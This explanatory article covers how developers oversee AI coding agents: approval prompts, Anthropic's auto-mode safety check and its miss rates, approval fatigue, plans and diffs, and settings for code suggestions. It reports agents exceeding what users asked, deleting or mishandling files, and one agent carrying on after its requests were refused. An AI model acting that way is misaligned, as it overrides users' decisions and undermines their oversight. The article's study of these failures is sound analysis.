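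In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

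Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model classified 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall. Users also chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

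According to Anthropic's earlier post on the design, Claude can edit files inside the project without any check because developers can review those changes in version control. For the discount calculation, auto mode therefore works like auto-accept. It might stop Claude from deleting the shop's database, but it wouldn't check the edit that halves customers' discounts.

Developers can also reduce the number of prompts by running an agent in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly.

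### Earned trust or fatigue

Many developers had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

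The company thought the gradual rise in auto-approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", and that the interruptions were a sign that experienced users still keep watch. If that is right, these developers have moved from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some evidence of calibrated trust, since we would expect developers with calibrated trust to give a better tool more freedom.

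The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic counted them per turn. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of interrupting a turn. If the turn becomes twice as long and the user watches no more closely, the chance rises to 9.8 percent. Turns probably get longer with experience. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each message led to about 12 actions when the user seemed expert at the task and about five when they seemed a novice. Also, users who approve actions automatically can't stop Claude by refusing a prompt, so they have to interrupt it.

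Users mostly interrupted Claude for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Experienced users may also differ from new ones in ways unrelated to learning. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, and that some of the rise may come from people changing a default they never liked.

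Developers may instead turn prompts off because they are tired of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

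Their survey supports both readings about equally. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. These groups may well overlap. In addition, 76.6 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, which suggests judgement more than exhaustion. But 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, and the tester study makes such self-reports hard to trust.

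*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and linked 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information. It concludes that too many uninformative prompts push people into allowing everything, which suggests fatigue. But reports of failures can't show how often automatic approval works well.

The two explanations also overlap. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so a developer who stops reading may be acting on trust as well as boredom. In the tester study, either would have led people to approve commands without reading them, because someone who reads a clearly dangerous command shouldn't approve it, however much they trust the agent. The rise in auto-approval probably comes from both, but the usage data can't show how much comes from each.

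The difference matters if a tool learns from past approvals. If those approvals express trust, the tool can reasonably stop asking about similar actions, but if people weren't reading the prompts, it would be treating their inattention as permanent permission. Anthropic's automated check has made a related mistake. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because they had approved something similar earlier.

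### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 percent did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

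That 61 percent is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who approved only one of the survey's seven types of action, such as internet access, without close review. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. Still, 21 percent of respondents often gave agents access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

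Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review the remaining requests less closely, so prompts may get the least attention where people rely on agents most.

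The survey suggests that individual prompts check for the wrong thing. When developers stepped in while an agent was working, 65 percent did so because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. (Respondents could choose several reasons.) An agent can rewrite the wrong part of a program through a long series of requests, none of which looks dangerous.

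These are all self-reports from volunteers. The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered suspiciously fast.

### Why a plan or diff may get a closer look

Reviewing a plan lets developers raise their most common objections in one place, before the agent has done any work and while they still have the task in mind. The plan describes the intended scope in ordinary language and covers decisions that developers tend to keep for themselves. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Approval prompts for shell commands concern how the work is done, which developers mostly leave to the agent.

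Rejecting a plan is also more useful than refusing a single command, because the developer can explain what is wrong and get a better plan. After a refused command, the agent may just look for another way to do the same thing. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

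*SWE-chat* (2026), which presents a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, offers some independent support. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1 percent of the agents' nearly two million actions, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before users stepped in. The paper concludes that users often redirect an agent at this point. Part of the pattern is automatic, though, because agents normally stop and wait for a reply after presenting a plan.

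A diff comes later than a plan, but it shows the exact change. To judge a command, the developer has to predict what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes diffs and plans as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and notes that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command.

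In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would explain closer attention to edits, but a code diff doesn't show what a delete command will do. People who inspect diffs may just be more careful.

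No experiment cited here planted the same mistake in a plan, a diff and a stream of prompts, so we don't know which helps developers catch the most mistakes. They also reveal different mistakes. A developer could rightly approve a plan to introduce `minimumOrder` and still end up with the wrong discount, because that error appears only in the diff. But diffs don't guarantee a careful review. In the same survey, 55 percent of developers said large or multi-file changes were difficult to review, and 51 percent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

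## Settings that let developers adjust suggestions

Developers who have too much to review can set their tools to show fewer, shorter or less conspicuous suggestions. These settings are separate from auto-accept and agents' permission modes, which determine what a tool may do without the developer's approval.

Each setting reduces one drawback and increases another. The tools named in the table are described in VS Code's *AI settings reference*, JetBrains' documentation for AI Assistant 2026.2, and Microsoft's *Better Control over Your Copilot Code Suggestions* (2025), which covers Visual Studio 2022 and 2026.

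| Control | Cost it lowers | Cost it raises | Current tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only on request | Interruptions | Missed help, and a wait after each request | Visual Studio |
| A pause before suggestions appear | Flicker while typing | A short delay | Visual Studio, VS Code |
| Snooze | Interruptions for a few minutes | Help missed in that time | VS Code |
| Frequency and confidence threshold | Reading bad suggestions | Good suggestions that never appear | JetBrains AI Assistant |
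| Limits by language or file type | Suggestions where they are rarely useful | All help in those files | VS Code, JetBrains AI Assistant |
| Partial acceptance | Losing good code because the rest is wrong | More decisions per suggestion | VS Code, Visual Studio |
| Collapsed edits | Clutter around the code | An extra step to see each edit | VS Code, Visual Studio |

### Asking for suggestions, or delaying them

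By default, Visual Studio requests a completion at every keystroke. Developers can turn this off and press a keyboard shortcut when they want a completion, and a small hint bar appears while Copilot generates it. Requesting completions manually removes nearly all the disruption, but developers then have to guess when a request would be worthwhile.

At Google, making an on-demand feature more visible increased its use. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes Transform Code, which lets developers select code and ask for a small edit in words. For a month, more than 10,000 engineers got a floating button beside any code they selected, while a similar group had only the menu item and keyboard shortcut. The button led to 40 percent more prompts and 64 percent more people using the feature at least once. Evidently, many engineers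 had a use for Transform Code but weren't starting it. Developers who deliberately choose on-demand completions already know the feature exists, so they would probably miss fewer chances to use it.

Delaying suggestions is a milder option. Visual Studio can wait until the developer stops typing before requesting a suggestion. VS Code lets developers set a minimum delay before a suggestion appears, and the default is zero.

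Snoozing suggestions, which some IntelliCode participants had requested, is useful when developers want to concentrate for a short time. In VS Code, each click adds five minutes to the snooze. Suggestions then resume automatically, which helps anyone who would forget to turn them back on.

### Filtering, shortening and hiding them

JetBrains uses one setting with three levels to control both the frequency of suggestions and the confidence required to show them, although these are different things. Focused keeps only suggestions that pass strict checks, Balanced filters more lightly, and Creative turns off all the filters and allows incomplete or speculative code. A reply in JetBrains' *What does the Completion Policy do?* warns that with Focused, completion can seem not to be working. The developer can't tell whether the filter is hiding suggestions or the model didn't produce any.

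It is reasonable for one setting to control both confidence and frequency, since a stricter confidence filter also means fewer suggestions. A separate frequency limit would still help developers who want at most one interruption every few minutes, regardless of the model's confidence.

Limits by language are cruder. VS Code turns on Copilot's inline suggestions for every language except plain text, Markdown and the commit message box. A developer can exclude other languages, but the shop's discount calculation and its tests are probably in the same language, so the limit would treat them alike.

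Partial acceptance is most useful for long suggestions. In the earlier example of a five-line function, each line has a 90 percent chance of being right. A developer who accepts only fully correct functions gets an average of 2.95 usable lines per suggestion. One who accepts line by line and stops at the first mistake gets 3.69, about a quarter more, but may have to make five decisions instead of one. In Visual Studio, the shortcuts for partial acceptance also replace whatever the same keys did before.

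Collapsed edits have the same weakness as the hint bar in the IntelliCode study. Visual Studio reduces this problem slightly by showing related edits in full once the developer has opened and accepted one, while unrelated edits stay hidden. For a rename, the developer would have to open only the first edit.

### Google's four groups

Murillo, Elizondo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Designing for Trust in AI-Powered Developer Tooling*, argue that developers should have more control because they react so differently to the same tool. According to Engineering Enablement's *Why developers lose trust in AI tools*, the researchers surveyed Google's developers, collecting more than 1,000 comments, and conducted in-depth interviews. They then grouped developers by their self-reported trust in AI tools and self-reported productivity.

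| Group | Typical attitude |
|---|---|
| High trust, high productivity | Forgives inaccurate suggestions and values many small gains |
| High trust, low productivity | Wants AI to make a bigger difference, and expects it to as it improves |
| Low trust, high productivity | Expects more from AI, and finds wrong suggestions more disruptive |
| Low trust, low productivity | Doesn't use AI, or finds it not worth the effort |

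Developers who have little trust in AI suggestions may want fewer of them, or want them only in certain situations. Those with high trust may want more suggestions, even if more of them are wrong.

The calculation leads to the same conclusion. With the invented figures used so far, a developer who can ignore a wrong suggestion without losing concentration should see any suggestion with more than a 16.7 percent chance of being right. For a developer who loses another 20 seconds to broken concentration each time a suggestion is wrong, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Both developers can judge the tool's accuracy correctly and still want different settings.

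Murillo and colleagues also conclude that the high-trust developers had an appropriate level of trust in AI and didn't rely on it blindly. Comments and interviews are weak evidence for that because they can't show how many errors these developers missed.

A strict filter could also raise developers' trust in the tool, because they would see only the most confident suggestions and find that more of them are right. That trust would fit the filtered suggestions, but it would be too high if a developer later loosened the filter or gave the same model a harder task.

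### Mock-ups of controls, statistics and quality indicators

For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in July and August 2022. For a week beforehand, participants noted moments when an AI tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them. Many said that suggestions were missing when they wanted help and got in the way when they didn't. One developer, who said that three good recommendations build trust but a single bad one destroys it, stopped reading multi-line suggestions after finding an early one unhelpful.

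In the second stage, 12 other developers discussed animated mock-ups of three kinds of feature.

The first was a set of controls. At the start of a project, the developer could choose a role for the AI, such as prototyping tool or programming tutor, and set the length, timing and checking of suggestions. The developer could also use sliders to choose which files the AI should take into account. Participants liked being able to set limits, and they also learned from the list of options what the tool could do. One wanted to turn everything off and then try the functions one by one. Another thought that managing the sliders could take more time than it saved, and a third suggested presets for people who don't know what the settings mean.

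The second was a dashboard of usage statistics, including acceptance rates and time saved. Several participants thought it would help them judge the tool, and one said that a figure for time saved would make them depend on Copilot more. Depending on it more would be a mistake if the figure counted undetected errors as successes, as acceptance rates do. Participants found the statistics hard to interpret, and one worried that employers would use them to evaluate staff.

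The third was a group of quality indicators: a confidence score for each suggestion, highlighting on the parts with the lowest confidence, and a warning when the file contained a kind of code unfamiliar to the model. One participant would have used the highlighting to decide where to look first. This seems the most promising of the three uses because it directs attention to particular code.

Nobody used working versions of these features, so the study shows what developers found appealing and worrying, not whether their trust became better calibrated.

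### Why confidence scores are hard to convey honestly

A label reading "90 percent" could mean that the code is probably right, that the developer will probably accept it, or that the model assigns this text a high probability as the next piece of code. These probabilities can differ a lot. The condition `total >= 100` is common in code, so a model could assign it a high probability even if it is wrong for this shop's discount.

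People also want different things from the same score. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said that even a suggestion with 20 percent confidence could be "still a win" if it needed only five lines of changes. Another feared that people would accept high-scoring code without thinking and reject good code because it scored low.

In *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) asked 56 professional developers to rate 33 possible settings. For both a display of confidence scores and a minimum confidence threshold, 87.5 percent said the setting was or would be useful, but only about 20 percent thought their tools had it. No other setting had such a large gap. Some respondents said they would accept lower-quality suggestions in certain situations, such as brainstorming.

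A threshold for hiding the worst suggestions is easier to offer honestly than a score, because the tool only has to rank suggestions correctly. It can label the levels "strict" and "relaxed" instead of giving percentages. If the tool displays a number, it should also show what that number measures, such as how often developers kept similar suggestions.

### Preferences for when and where suggestions appear

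In *Understanding User Mental Models in AI-Driven Code Completion Tools*, Desolda, Esposito and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people, in eight groups of seven, to design their ideal tool. A group could support several options.

| Question | Groups in favour |
|---|---|
| When should suggestions appear? | Automatically when the need is obvious and otherwise on request: 6; only on request: 5; automatically: 4 |
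| Where should they appear? | Sidebar: 6; in the code: 5; popup: 3; depending on length: 2 |

The support for sidebars and popups is surprising, because most programmers in the IntelliCode experiments wanted to see changes in the code and disliked popups. Those programmers had tried the designs on real edits, whereas Desolda and colleagues' participants were imagining them. Nearly all the participants in Desolda's study were third-year computer science students, and 29 of the 56 had never used a code completion tool. Participants also favored the sidebar mainly for long suggestions or lists of alternatives.

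Seven of the eight groups discussed how much code a suggestion should contain. Some wanted no more than a single function, while others wanted whole classes or files. Four groups preferred a minimal suggestion first, with more on request, partly so that developers would keep thinking for themselves.

Desolda and colleagues conclude that tools should be highly customisable. The disagreement among developers supports this, but it also means that no default will please everyone, and most people may never change the default.

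### Most developers keep the defaults

In Koshchenko and colleagues' survey, 17.9 percent of respondents said they actively customised their AI tools, half had changed a few options, and 8.9 percent hadn't known they could. Developers in general probably customise less. The researchers invited 3,000 members of a JetBrains panel to take a survey about settings, and the 56 who completed it are likely to be unusually interested in the subject.

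Some respondents may also have been asking for settings they already had. JetBrains' three filtering levels come close to a confidence threshold, and 38 percent of respondents used JetBrains AI Assistant. Settings can be hard to find because companies scatter them. Copilot's, for example, are spread across the GitHub account, the editor and project files. Murillo and colleagues recommend providing several routes to the same settings, explaining the trade-offs clearly and choosing defaults carefully.

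Companies have chosen very different defaults. VS Code displays edits in full with no added delay, while JetBrains made Focused, its strictest level, the default in version 2025.2. Developers who get too many suggestions can see the problem and look for a setting, but those who get too few can't know what they are missing. That is a reason not to make the default filter too strict, although annoyed developers may turn the whole feature off instead of adjusting it.

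Asking new users a question or two could help. Desolda and colleagues built a prototype, ATHENA, that asks about programming experience and chooses settings to match, but they admit they picked those settings arbitrarily. In their example, an intermediate developer starts with suggestions only on request but immediately switches to automatic ones.

Developers also need a fast way to change the few settings that depend on the task. Koshchenko and colleagues asked seven survey participants to arrange the 33 settings between a main settings window and a quick-access panel beside the chat, leaving out any they didn't want. They put 66 percent of their choices in the main window and 14 percent in the panel. Participants saw code style as something to set once per project, while six of the seven wanted to switch models from the panel. Participants also proposed task-specific profiles that would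 change a group of settings at once.

### One developer, two tasks

Suppose customers of the shop complain that they are getting half the promised discount. The developer looking for the cause traces a calculation through several files and has little use for new code until the cause is clear. The next day, the same developer writes tests that differ only in a few values, for orders of 99, 100 and 101 dollars.

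| Setting | Debugging | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering | On request, or snoozed | Automatic, after a short pause |
| Filtering | Strict | Balanced |
| Acceptance | A word or line at a time | Line by line, checking each expected result |
| Edits elsewhere in the file | Collapsed | Shown in full |

An eye-tracking study at the University of California, Berkeley, gives some support for treating the tasks differently. In *How customization supports developer engagement*, Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025) report that student developers gave the AI chat less than 1 percent of their visual attention when interpreting difficult code, but nearly 19 percent during mechanical work. They sometimes ignored correct suggestions that would have saved them time. The study measured attention to chat, though, and students might treat inline suggestions differently. The students in Pu and colleagues'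 study found unrequested help less disruptive while debugging than while implementing, so an offer to explain an error after a failed run may be worth leaving enabled.

To estimate roughly how much the settings could matter, suppose the tool could make 30 suggestions an hour, of which ten have a 90 percent chance of being right, ten have a 50 percent chance and ten have a 20 percent chance. As before, reading a suggestion takes 5 seconds and a correct one saves 30. During debugging, each suggestion also disrupts the developer's concentration for 20 seconds.

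| Suggestions shown | Seconds saved in an hour of debugging | Seconds saved in an hour of writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −270 | 330 |
| Only the ten most likely to be right | 20 | 220 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Showing every suggestion in both hours saves one minute in total, and filtering strictly in both saves four. Switching between the two settings saves almost six minutes, but the advantage over strict filtering disappears if the developer spends a minute in a settings window for each switch. A one-click profile would preserve most of that advantage.

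These figures assume that the developer catches every error. If half the errors in the tests got through, showing all 30 suggestions would lose nearly half an hour, while showing only the best ten would still save 70 seconds. Errors are likely to get through in tests because suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code, as VS Code's guide to inline suggestions warns. If the shop's code wrongly gives the discount to an order of exactly 100 dollars, the suggested test may check for that same wrong result and pass.
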